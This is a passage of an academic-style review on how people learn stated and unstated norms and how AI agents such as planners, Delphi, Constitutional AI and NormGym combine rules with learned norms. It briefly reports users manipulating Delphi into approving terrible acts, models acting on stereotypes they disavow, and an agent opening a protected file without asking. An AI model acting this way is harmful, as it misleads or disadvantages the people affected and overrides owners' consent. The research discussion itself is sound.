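The table applies this to a recommended symbol that wins only 30% of the time.

| Strength of the instruction (b) | Value the person ends up with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.79 |

If nobody has said anything about a symbol that wins 70% of the time, its value settles at 0.70. Once b is above about 2.3, a person will therefore value the worse symbol more highly, and further experience will not correct the mistake.

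The distortion may not happen during learning. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, told people that one symbol had "the best chance of being correct" when it did not. The 103 people in their analysis made 240 choices with feedback and then 90 without. The false advice again influenced them, but in the best model they learned the payoffs normally and gave the recommended symbol a fixed bonus when choosing. *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis* likewise describes the proposals about the mechanism as conflicting.

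The difference would matter if somebody withdrew the advice. A person who had only been adding a bonus could drop it and choose well immediately, but a person whose learning was distorted would have to learn the values again. Both may happen in different parts of the brain. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, people learned which of two cues predicted something unpleasant and were then told that the cues had swapped roles. Responses in the striatum and part of the frontal cortex reversed as soon as people were told, but responses in the amygdala did not. Someone can evidently accept a new rule while part of their brain still reacts according to the old one.

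Nobody in these experiments demanded that anyone choose a symbol, so they are not experiments on norms, but the same thing could easily happen with a norm. Suppose a colleague tells a newcomer that people in the office don't talk in the lift. The newcomer may take every silent ride as confirmation and every chat as an exception, and so keep following a norm that the office does not have.

A stated rule does not always override what people have learned from experience. In the letter experiments, the old habit persisted long after people had learned the new rule. Timing probably explains much of the difference between this result and Doll's. Doll's participants heard the instruction before they had any experience of the symbols, while Shiffrin and Schneider's participants had already practiced for 2,100 trials when the rule changed.

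### Turning habits into reasons

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Cushman considers movement in the opposite direction. People who rationalize act first, then work out beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable, and then often adopt them. This looks like self-deception, but Cushman argues that it has a useful function:

1. Habits, instincts and norms influence behaviour without weighing up beliefs and desires, as reasoning does.
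2. They often contain useful information, because past rewards have shaped people's habits, natural selection has shaped their instincts, and cultural evolution has shaped their norms.
3. Reasoning can't use this information directly, because a habit doesn't come with a statement of what it is good for.
4. People who ask what would have made their own act reasonable will often arrive at true beliefs and useful desires.
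5. If they adopt these, they can reason better in situations that the original habit or norm does not cover.

Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. It is a fiction because the person did not act for that reason, and useful because it improves later decisions. For example, a dinner guest may wait for the host to sit down before eating, as she learned to do in childhood. When asked why, she says that starting early would make the host feel like a waiter. She may never have thought of this before, but it could be close to the reason the norm has lasted. The explanation also helps her decide what to do at a barbecue, where the host may not sit down all evening.

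Some of the commentaries published with the article doubt that rationalization improves beliefs. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn considers it irrational and self-serving, but agrees that it can be useful. A person protecting her good opinion of herself will choose a flattering reason over an informative one. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka suggest that the main benefit of rationalization may be to make people more predictable, and therefore more attractive to cooperate with. Adopting a false reason could do this too. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalization is rare compared with ordinary reasoning, in which case people would not learn much from it.

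The argument also depends on there being something useful to extract. When shoppers praised the knit of the rightmost of four identical stockings, their reason could not reveal any useful information behind the choice, because a preference for whatever is on the right contains none. Cushman's conclusion requires only that habits and norms are useful often enough, but a person who is rationalizing usually can't tell whether what drove their own choice was useful.

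Step 4 has a further problem with implicit norms. Cushman, Young and Hauser found that most people they asked could not state the distinction between means and side effects that their own ratings followed, and some named a principle that contradicted those ratings. A defender of the argument could reply that the dinner guest's reason is useful even if it doesn't describe exactly when she waits. That is fair, but it limits the conclusion. Rationalizing may help people guess what a norm is for, but comparing their verdicts on pairs of cases is a better way to find out where it applies.

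### Learning a norm from one demonstration

Children sometimes put a norm into words before they have practised it. Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2011) showed three-year-olds an adult who did something unfamiliar with an object but never said that this was the right way to do it. The researchers varied whether the adult seemed to be teaching the child, and whether the adult treated the action as familiar or seemed to improvise it. Then a puppet handled the object differently.

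Children objected to the puppet mainly when the adult had treated the action as familiar, whether or not the adult had seemed to be teaching. This is some evidence against Heyes's suggestion that such children are only surprised by a change, because the puppet departed from what they had seen even when the adult had not treated the action as familiar. But surprise could still explain the result, since an adult who acts with confidence may lead a child to expect the same action more strongly next time.

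In 2016 Schmidt, Tomasello and two colleagues reported that three-year-olds inferred a norm even from a single action that an adult seemed to do spontaneously, and then enforced it on others. The children were mistaken, because no community followed or demanded the action. Assuming norms this readily may still be useful to young children, who are new to nearly everything, if adults soon correct the errors.

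In *How we learn social norms*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that people usually learn a norm gradually, in three stages. Someone who moves to a city where residents sort their rubbish, for example, begins in the *pre-learning* stage. She looks for signs of a norm, such as labelled bins, a neighbour's frown or an explanation, and forms a first guess about what to do. In the *reinforcement learning* stage she acts on the guess, sees how people react, and corrects it by the difference between the reaction she expected and the one she got. In the *internalization* stage the norm becomes her own, and she sorts her rubbish even when nobody is watching and the neighbours have stopped.

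Zhang and colleagues admit that it is unclear how the mind stores an internalized norm. They suggest that a person might store it as a personal value, as a record of what the majority does, or as a default for moments of uncertainty. The second option is hard to reconcile with their definition of internalization. If the newcomer sorts her rubbish because most people do, she should stop when most people stop, so she has not internalized the norm by that definition.

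Zhang and colleagues based their proposed model on a review of other research. They say that existing experimental tasks are poorly suited to testing it, because few control how people learn a norm. The experiments with children suggest that the stages need not come in order. A three-year-old who corrects a puppet after one demonstration is holding others to the norm before she has received any feedback on her own behaviour.

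### Acting by completing patterns

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models people as if each had a language model in the brain. In this model, a person acts by predicting what somebody like them would do and then doing it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in more detail and uses it to explain how explicit norms become implicit.

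The model has three parts. A *workspace* holds whatever the person currently has in mind. A *memory* stores past experiences and things people have said. A *pattern-completion network*, trained on the language and customs of a culture, continues whatever is in the workspace, much as a language model continues a text. In simplified form,

next thought ~ p( · | the situation, retrieved memories, thoughts so far)

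where p is the network and the symbol ~ means that the thought is drawn at random according to the probabilities the network assigns. The person's final thought is the action. Often the process amounts to answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

In the researchers' example, Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, that continuation becomes less likely. If there were a plate instead of the banana, Alice wouldn't need to remember a rule against eating plates, because the network already makes eating one very unlikely.

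The ban on apples is an explicit norm, and it affects what Alice does only when she retrieves it into the workspace. Leibo and colleagues compare this to *in-context learning*, in which a language model changes its behaviour because of text it has just received, while its connections stay the same. Implicit norms are stored in the connections in Alice's brain. If she keeps recalling the ban and acting on it, and perhaps if her brain replays those episodes during sleep, these connections will gradually change until she can follow the ban without recalling it. Leibo and colleagues compare this to further training of a language model.

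They describe this as an explicit norm becoming an implicit one, but Alice, like the cashier, may still be able to state the ban after years of avoiding apples automatically. Leibo and colleagues describe this case more accurately when they say that a practised explicit norm may end up "functioning like" an implicit norm.

The theory also treats rationalization as pattern completion, in which people fill in a plausible reason for what they have just done. Leibo and colleagues cite patients in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When the right half prompts an action, the left half, which controls speech, confidently produces a reason unrelated to the real cause. These cases show how easily people produce reasons, but they don't support Cushman's hope that the reasons will be informative.

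The 2026 paper draws on existing findings and on comparisons with language models, in proportions that vary from claim to claim. Neither paper's argument depends on a new experiment with people.

| Claim | Evidence from people | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal moves explicit norms out of memory and into the network | Research on how memories of events become general knowledge | That norms follow the same path, as a model changes with further training |
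| People act by predicting what comes next | Language models predict much of the brain's response to language | That people also choose actions in this way |
| Distraction disrupts explicit norms and spares implicit ones | Mixed results on memory load and moral dilemmas | That deliberation is a long chain of generated thoughts, which a second task interrupts |
| Implicit norms win when the two conflict | People sometimes argue themselves out of an obligation they felt at first | That implicit norms resist argument, as trained behaviour outlasts a change of prompt |

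Leibo and colleagues' last claim, that people cannot reason their way out of an implicit norm and that only repetition will change it, is the most doubtful. The letter experiments fit this claim, since people kept looking for the old targets even after they knew the targets had changed. But Doll's participants followed an instruction even though the results of their own choices contradicted it. The theory could explain both results if implicit norms strengthen with practice, but then neither explicit nor implicit norms would take precedence in general.

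Some of Cushman's participants rejected the contact principle although their own ratings had followed it. A good test of Leibo and colleagues' account would be to give such people new pairs of stories a week later. If the account is right, their ratings should still follow the principle. The ratings of a second group, who practised rating such pairs equally without hearing any argument, should change more.

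Leibo and colleagues also claim that their theory is simpler than its rivals. Theories of rational choice need a process that maximises some value and a list of what each person values, whereas theirs needs only pattern completion. But the network first has to absorb a whole culture, so much of the complexity has moved into its training. A network that has learned from descriptions of almost everything people do can imitate most behaviour, including behaviour that comes from stored rules or past rewards, so its success at imitation is weak evidence about which mechanism people use. The 2024 paper makes a more modest claim for the model, that a theory should be judged by its usefulness and need not describe how people "really are".

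## Artificial agents that combine explicit rules with implicit norms

A designer who wants a machine to use both stated rules and learned know-how has to decide where to put the rules. The rules can guide a planner, correct a system that learned from examples, or be part of the text used to train a language model. Some of these designs closely follow an account of human norms, while others use little more than its vocabulary.

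### Rules that steer a planner

In 2019, Malle and colleagues sketched how a robot could plan using the context-specific norms they had described in people. Prescriptions would give the robot goals, permissions would confirm goals it already had, and prohibitions would stop it from pursuing a goal in a forbidden way. Comparing every possible plan with every norm would take too much computation, so the robot would start from the few prescriptions that its surroundings activate. If someone gave it a task that matched none of these prescriptions, it could ask before going ahead.

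Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, had already built the part of such a robot that settles conflicts. Their simulated vacuum cleaner has up to four norms, each a formula in temporal logic with a weight for its importance:

- Keep all the rooms clean (weight 1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Avoid damage to yourself (weight 200).
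- Don't injure people or allow them to come to harm (weight 40,000).

The robot cannot always obey all of these. It cannot even keep the rooms clean at every moment, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. A planner that simply maximised the chance of obeying everything would then have nothing to go on, since that chance would be zero whatever the robot did. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend any norm for one step at a time, at a price:

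violation cost = sum over every step t of γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

With γ set to 0.99, later violations count slightly less than earlier ones. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a simple device that tracks whether events so far are consistent with the formula. While the robot suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays in the same state, as if the step had not happened. The planner then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected cost.

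| Situation | Cost of each option | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but will dry up in three steps | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waits |
| There is broken glass, and a person in the next room may walk in | Leave it for one step: 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuums, damaging itself |
| The same, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

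The robot is right to interrupt the call, but it then leaves broken glass on the floor for ever because of the value of γ, the discount factor. The penalty for never cleaning the room again is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If γ were 0.995, that penalty would be 200, the total for leaving the glass would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum it up instead. Somebody who read only the four norms and their weights could not have predicted this behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

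The computation needed also grows exponentially with the number of norms, because each added norm doubles the combinations of norms that the robot could keep or suspend at each step. Four norms give 16 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. In the experiments by Malle's group, people typed an average of about six prescriptions or five prohibitions for a single scene, and eleven norms would give 2,048 combinations. Retrieving only the norms relevant to the context would therefore greatly reduce the computation. However, Kasenberg and Scheutz left the choice of relevant norms to future work, so their robot tests examine how an agent might weigh norms but not how it might retrieve them.

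Their designer also has to supply the weights. In a follow-up, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), an agent that already has the formulas learns the weights by watching a demonstrator. The algorithm searches for weights that make the best norm-following behaviour match the demonstrator's as closely as possible. The test used a nine-cell grid with one good cell, where the demonstrator should spend its time, and one bad cell on the direct route there. If the demonstrator takes a longer route around the bad cell, this shows that it gives weight to avoiding that cell.

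This approach keeps the norms as rules and learns only their strengths, which resembles Malle's proposal that norms make demands of varying strength. But the demonstrations came from the researchers' own planner, so the test could not show that human behaviour fits fixed weights. When two norms never conflict in the demonstrations, there is also little evidence of which matters more.

Neufeld argues in a doctoral thesis that temporal logic is not expressive enough for reasoning about norms. The vacuum robot's formulas, for example, describe what should be true over time but contain no symbols for obligation or permission, so the robot can't derive a new obligation from those it has. Neufeld proposes a separate module that changes a learning agent's internal processes so that the agent complies with norms as far as possible.

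### Rules that an agent infers

A robot in an unfamiliar community would have to learn the norms as well as their weights. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated a small world in which agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms. One required cleaners to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty, and another required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. A newcomer watched for 300 steps and had to work out which of 68 possible norms were in force, without being told and without anyone punishing violations.

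The newcomer assumes that everyone shares the same norms but has their own desires, which is how Tan and Ong proposed that people reason. It then updates its belief in each norm:

P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm)

To estimate P(actions | norm), the newcomer works out what the other agents would plan to do if the norm held, and treats actions with a higher planned value as more likely. An agent walking past ripe apples is evidence of a norm against taking them, because an agent unconstrained by any norm would probably have planned to take them.

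Suppose an agent passes apples on somebody else's land. It would leave them 40% of the time if it were free to take them, and 95% of the time if a norm forbade taking them. The newcomer initially gives the norm a 5% probability of existing and adopts the norm once that probability reaches 95%.

| What the newcomer has seen | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| Apples left once | 11% |
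| Apples left three times | 41% |
| Apples left five times | 80% |
| Apples left seven times | 96% |
| Apples left seven times, then taken once | 65% |

When five norms were in force, the newcomer had learned 83% of them by the end. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare this with the millions of steps that model-free learners need. But only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through its period of observation. If it found about four of the five real norms, it had also adopted roughly nine that did not exist.

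Some of the invented norms overlapped with real ones. The newcomer judged each norm as if it were the only one, so evidence for a rule about a river that is 30% dirty could also support a rule about one that is 40% dirty. Other mistakes are easier to imagine a person making. The newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty because it had never seen anyone do so, but that was because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also remained unsure that farmers were required to pay cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the newcomer took this difficulty as evidence that there was no such norm.

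In another experiment, agents died and were replaced by inexperienced ones. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600. Obligations applied only to particular roles, so a new cleaner had just one other cleaner to learn from. Agents unsure of the norms also chose again every ten steps which ones to follow, and could drop an obligation halfway through fulfilling it. Groups that started with no norms converged on shared ones, though many of these were useless.

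The newcomer learns quickly partly because its designers gave it a language for norms and a list of candidate norms. It could not learn a norm missing from that list, such as how long to pause before answering a question. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that practices and rituals may be better stored as habits or skills. They add that recognising compliant behaviour is usually easier than producing it, so an agent might act from learned habit and use a stated rule to check its behaviour.

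### A controller between fast and slow solvers

The SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") project builds the division into the agent itself. Its design follows Daniel Kahneman's popular account of fast and slow thinking rather than a theory of norms. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested a version that navigates a grid of 81 cells. The agent loses 4 points for each move, gains 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for breaking a constraint, such as a ban on blue cells or on moving left.

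For each move, a fast solver proposes an action based on past journeys. A controller accepts it if the system has enough experience of that cell, the journey is going about as well as usual, and the fast solver is confident enough. Otherwise the controller considers whether it is worth using the slow solver, which deliberates over the options. If there is time, it usually calculates

(expected reward from the slow solver − expected reward from the fast move) / (time the slow solver needs / time remaining)

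and calls the slow solver if the result is above a threshold. Suppose the slow solver should lose 20 points and the fast move 45, and deliberating takes one second. With ten seconds left, the result is 25 / 0.1 = 250. With two seconds left, it is 25 / 0.5 = 50. If the threshold is 100, the controller deliberates in the first case but not in the second.

Ganapini and colleagues report that combining the two solvers improved rewards and shortened decision times overall. The system mostly used the slow solver at first and moved to the fast one as it gained experience, much as people stop working through a rule once they have practised it. They also report that its routes were more human-like than those of either solver alone. However, they measured human-likeness against a mathematical model of how people choose between options, and the slow solver used the same kind of model, so this result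 is at best indirect evidence that the system behaves like a person.

The grid experiment is also a limited test of norms, because nobody in the grid demands anything. Both solvers deal with the same penalties, and the controller chooses between them by effort and expected reward. The result therefore doesn't support assigning stated norms to the slow solver and unstated norms to the fast one, and research on moral judgement gives designers reason to avoid that division.

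*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, SOFAI-LM, in which the fast solver is a language model and the slow solver is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. The controller has also changed. It now gives the fast model feedback on errors in its answer and lets it try again, and uses the slow model only if these attempts fail.

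One test was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. The controller scores each attempt by the fraction of connections that join points of different colours. Suppose the connections are AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, and the model colours A, C and E red and B and D blue. Only A and C clash, so the score is 4/5. The controller reports the clash, and the model can fix it by making C green if a third colour is allowed.

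With up to 15 attempts, the fast model solved more problems than the reasoning model in both graph colouring and debugging code. Most of the improvement came within the first five attempts. It is unclear whether the fast model was also quicker, because Khandelwal and colleagues describe the reasoning model as faster on average in one sentence and much slower in another.

This design depends on a reliable way to check answers. A program can count clashing colours or run code, but no comparable program can judge whether a joke is appropriate at a funeral. For norms of that kind, the controller would need the same unstated knowledge that it was supposed to check. SOFAI-LM would be much better suited to norms with clear conditions, such as a limit on who may see a patient's records.

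### Learned judgements and explicit constraints

A system could also learn moral judgements from examples, with stated rules used to correct its worst mistakes. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents Delphi, a language model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgements that the researchers compiled from existing data. Delphi judged that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not, without being given a rule about friends or news. But after the researchers put a demonstration online, people sometimes got it to approve of terrible acts by adding a pleasant consequence to the description.

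A later hybrid version of Delphi adds moral rules as constraints. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people should adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The system selects the verdict most consistent with both Delphi's learned judgements and the rules. A strong rule against killing could then outweigh Delphi's favourable judgement of a killing described as making everyone happy.

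The rule, however well worded, helps only if the system recognises that it applies. Someone could describe a killing without using that word, and the system would need learned knowledge of language and the world to recognise it. Cushman suggested that, similarly, an automatic process in people determines when a rule comes to mind.

### Written principles in language models

Designers can give language models explicit norms in words. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* explains that engineers first train the model on the revised answers. They then have the trained model's answers judged against the principles and use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers during further training. This process turns the written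 norms into changes in the model's connections. Leibo and colleagues proposed that rehearsal does something similar in people.

OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* makes more use of the rules when the model answers. It trains the model to reason about the company's policies in its chain of thought, the text it writes before an answer. The training examples contain this reasoning but not the policy text, so the model learns to recall the policies itself. OpenAI justifies the method by arguing that earlier models had to infer the intended standards from large numbers of labelled examples.

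A model trained in this way stores the policy across its connections, but it can also state the policy and apply it step by step, in something like deliberation. A simple division into explicit and implicit norms would miss this combination. The reasoning takes extra computation, but the contractualist paper cites evidence that it makes models more helpful and less harmful.

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, but keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make it harder for someone to talk a model into bad behaviour, but argues that they cannot anticipate every situation and that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it more than intended. For example, a model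 trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting people's needs.

That last argument is about how training generalises, so experiments could test it. Researchers could train one copy of a model to follow the narrow rule and another to use judgement in the same conversations, and compare how the two copies treat people in unrelated conversations. If the rule-trained copy became more self-protective there, the concern raised in the constitution would be justified. If it changed only how it talked about professional help, the case for preferring judgement would have to rest on the situations that rules fail to anticipate.

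### Choosing a method for each case

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should choose in each case whether to apply a rule, simulate a negotiation or ask the people affected, as the contractualist theory says people do. Rules would be stored results of earlier bargaining, and the system could reopen that bargaining when circumstances changed. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but all the neighbours are at a party and have agreed to the music, a system that understood the purpose of the ban could recognise an exception.

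The paper gives one way to express the choice as mathematics. For an arrangement x, multiply together what each affected person gains compared with having no agreement. Two people who gain 4 each have a product of 16, while gains of 7 and 1 give a product of only 7, although both pairs add up to 8. The system then chooses the method m that maximises

expected value of [product of everyone's gains under the arrangement that m finds − cost of using m]

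Subtracting a method's cost from the product of people's gains makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. If two people's gains and the cost are measured in pence instead of pounds, the product becomes 10,000 times as large but the cost only 100 times as large, so slow methods would seem far more worthwhile. The arrangement with the highest product would stay the same, so the unit affects only how much effort to spend on finding it. The paper presents the formula as one possibility, and a workable system would need a common scale for benefits and effort.

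To test the general idea, the researchers wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, an agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it cannot reach the collaborator. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and imagining a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Four language models each answered under four kinds of prompt, and the researchers measured effort by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the models' responses.

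| Prompt | Accuracy | Length of response |
|---|---|---|
| Just give a verdict | High on easy cases, lower on hard ones | Very short |
| Find the relevant rule and apply it | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Longest |
| First decide which of these two methods to use | High on easy cases, better than the rule prompt on hard ones | In between |

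When told to choose a method, the models tended to use rules for easy cases and to simulate negotiations more often for hard ones, so they could evidently adjust their effort. The prompt seemed to help most with o4-mini, the smallest model in the test. The models also did well when asked only for a verdict, which suggests that they had learned much of this judgement before anyone told them how to reason.

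"Accuracy" here means agreement with answers the researchers had chosen. In the hard cases, they defined the right answer as the one an ideal negotiation would produce, so the negotiation prompt gave the models the same method that defined success. The experiment shows that language models can reason this way, but it can't show that their answers are right or that the people affected would accept them. For instance, the collaborator might well have agreed to let the agent open the file and still object that it did so without asking.

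### When a model's statements and behaviour differ

A language model can break a norm even when its answers to direct questions are consistent with it. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested this in 2025 with eight language models trained to behave in line with human values. Such models usually reject stereotypes when asked about them directly. Bai's team gave them a version of a word-association test that psychologists use to measure implicit bias in people, and also asked them to choose between candidates for different roles. The models' answers reflected common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

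The choices between candidates are stronger evidence than the pairing of groups with unpleasant words, which may just reflect associations common in the training text. A model that gives somebody a worse role because of their group is acting on such an association. Developers who train a model to say that it treats everyone equally therefore cannot assume that they have also trained it to do so. The mismatch also does not show that the model has two separate systems, since one network can produce different answers to different questions.

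A newer test, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lets researchers compare how well an agent behaves when it has to discover a norm and when it is told the norm. *NormGym* placed language models in simulated cafés, shops and similar places with 5 to 9 other agents. Each place had one hidden norm, and all 50 norms were arbitrary so that a model could not rely on what it already knew. Agents were always physically able to break the norm, but an offender was marked for one step with a red X that everybody could see.

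The newcomer had 200 steps to pursue its own goals, watch the others, and write down what it believed the norm was. The researchers then tested it in new situations with its final written belief. It succeeded only if it completed its task without any violations. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after telling it the norm, and recruited 50 people to show that the tasks were possible.

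| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stay out of a marked area | 69% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | Move only on certain turns | 49% | 46% | 85% | 100% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 67% | 21% | 92% | 88% |
| Allocation | Take seats in a set order | 30% | 49% | 85% | 67% |
| All norms | | 55% | 44% | 91% | 88% |

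GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was finding out the norm. Telling it the norm raised its success rate by almost 47 percentage points and left a gap of about 9 points. This small gap directly measures how often a model can be told the right norm and still fail to follow it, though in a few cases the model may have simply failed to finish the task. The gap was widest for norms of procedure and allocation, which require an agent to keep track of what has already happened or who has taken what.

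The researchers reported the best human performance on each norm, not the average. Each participant tried two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. The table therefore shows that people can solve most of these tasks, but not that a typical person would outperform Claude Opus 5.

### Learning from what others do

According to Li and colleagues, the models' written beliefs improved most after the models had broken the norm themselves, less after they had seen another agent break it, and hardly at all after they had watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and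 on their own violations.

Part of this weakness may come from how the researchers set up the models' memory. A model could see only the last ten steps, its reasoning about them, and a permanent record of violations. Harmless behaviour therefore disappeared from view, while red Xs stayed on the record. A person who noticed 173 harmless moves could remember seeing many, but the model could never see them all at once. The memory setup doesn't explain why the model learned less from other agents' violations than from its own, since both kinds stayed on the record.

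The simulated newcomers of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan learned from compliance alone, but they had a list of possible norms and a method for calculating what each agent would have done without any norms. A language model has to generate the possible norms itself and then detect what other agents are avoiding. An obvious next experiment would be to give the model that calculation as a tool. The model could propose norms in words, and a Bayesian program could track how well each one fits all the behavior observed so far.

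Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from 0% to at most 13.7%. The best result came from training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Even then, it hardly revised its beliefs after watching others.

The researchers also trained reinforcement learners that stored no written norm, for a million steps on each norm. On access norms, the best version succeeded in 44% of tests in the place where it had practised but only 8% in new places, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69% in both. One would expect this difference between a learner that has stored values for particular places and one that has stored a rule it can apply elsewhere. But the reinforcement learners did poorly on the tasks in general, so their failure doesn't show that every agent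 without a written norm would do as badly.

NormGym tests how well an agent can discover an unstated norm, but all 50 of its norms are easy to state once found. The language models had to state them, because they could take only their written beliefs from the learning phase into the test. People who know how long to look at a stranger could not pass a test like that, even though they follow the norm every day. To cover implicit norms, NormGym's simulated café would need some norms that depend on fine degrees of timing or distance, and newcomers would need a way to keep what they had learned without putting it into words.

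## Whether human psychology supports a hybrid design

Designers can draw two opposite lessons from the way people follow norms. One is that a machine should combine stated rules with learned know-how because people do. The other is that written rules are a poor basis for a machine because so much of what people follow never gets written down. The argument for a hybrid goes like this:

1. People handle their communities' norms well.
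2. They do so by combining norms they can state with norms they cannot.
3. They succeed because of this combination.
4. Artificial agents that work among people face the same demands.
5. So artificial agents should combine the two kinds of norm as well.

### How well people handle norms

People generally handle norms well in everyday life. They mostly keep quiet in libraries and wait their turn in shops, for example. But a community's norms consist of what its members do and demand, so as a group they could hardly fail to follow them. Norms that people found hard to learn would also tend to die out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposed bias that makes information about norms easier to remember than other information about behaviour. If norms and human minds have adapted to each other, people's success is weak evidence of how a machine with a different kind of memory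 would cope.

People can also badly misjudge what their own community thinks. In a study published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at a little over 5 and the average student's at about 7. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases like this, where most members of a group privately have doubts about something but believe that most others accept it. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, though the women's did not.

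The students may still have been right about what others did and demanded. If people drink at parties and tease anyone who abstains, because each thinks the rest approve, then drinking is a norm even though few would have chosen it. A machine that learned from watching the parties would learn this norm correctly and help to keep it going. An anonymous questionnaire would reveal that few people wanted the norm, so observing behaviour and asking people what they think are both necessary.

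### Whether the combination explains the success

People clearly follow some norms they can state and some they cannot. How the two kinds work together is much less clear, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists this as an open challenge for theories of normative cognition.

The argument also relies on an unacknowledged inference from which norms people can state to how a machine should store its norms. A person or a language model can state a norm without having stored it as a rule. The human case therefore supports building agents that can both state rules and act on norms they cannot state, but it does not show that these agents need the two kinds of storage that define a hybrid architecture.

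It is also unclear whether combining explicit and implicit norms is what makes people succeed. People also live among others who correct them, and the Encyclopedia describes tendencies to copy the majority and to copy successful people. A newcomer with a poor grasp of local norms can get by if she copies her neighbours and apologises when they frown. Her success then depends largely on her neighbours, and a robot that nobody dares to correct would do worse than a person even if it stored its norms in the same way.

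An experiment could separate these causes. Newcomers to a simulated community might learn its norms from a list of rules, from examples, or from both, with the same total study time. Other members would then correct half of each group. If the newcomers given both did best on unfamiliar cases even without corrections, the combination would be one of the causes. The experimenters should also change one norm halfway through, since rules may help most when a norm has to change.

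### Whether machines need the same division

People can keep only about four items in mind at once, and they think slowly. Nobody can go through an office handbook before answering the phone, so people have to turn much of it into habit. A language model can take in the whole handbook with every request. If people rely on habits mainly because their working memory is small, a model might not need that part of the human design.

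Machines have limits too, however. The vacuum robot needed more computation for each added norm, and language models need extra computation to reason about a policy. This might also make it worthwhile for machines to handle routine cases with learned responses. But engineers would find out which cases to handle that way by measuring the machine, and the division need not match the one in people, whose explicit norms are often the ones they apply fastest.

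Another reason for having implicit norms, which applies to machines as much as to people, is that a verbal rule can leave out information needed to follow it. "Don't stand too close" doesn't specify the right speaking distance, so a robot has to get it from measurements or examples, however large its memory. This is a better argument for giving machines some learned norms than the fact that people have them, because it depends on what sentences can convey rather than on how brains work.

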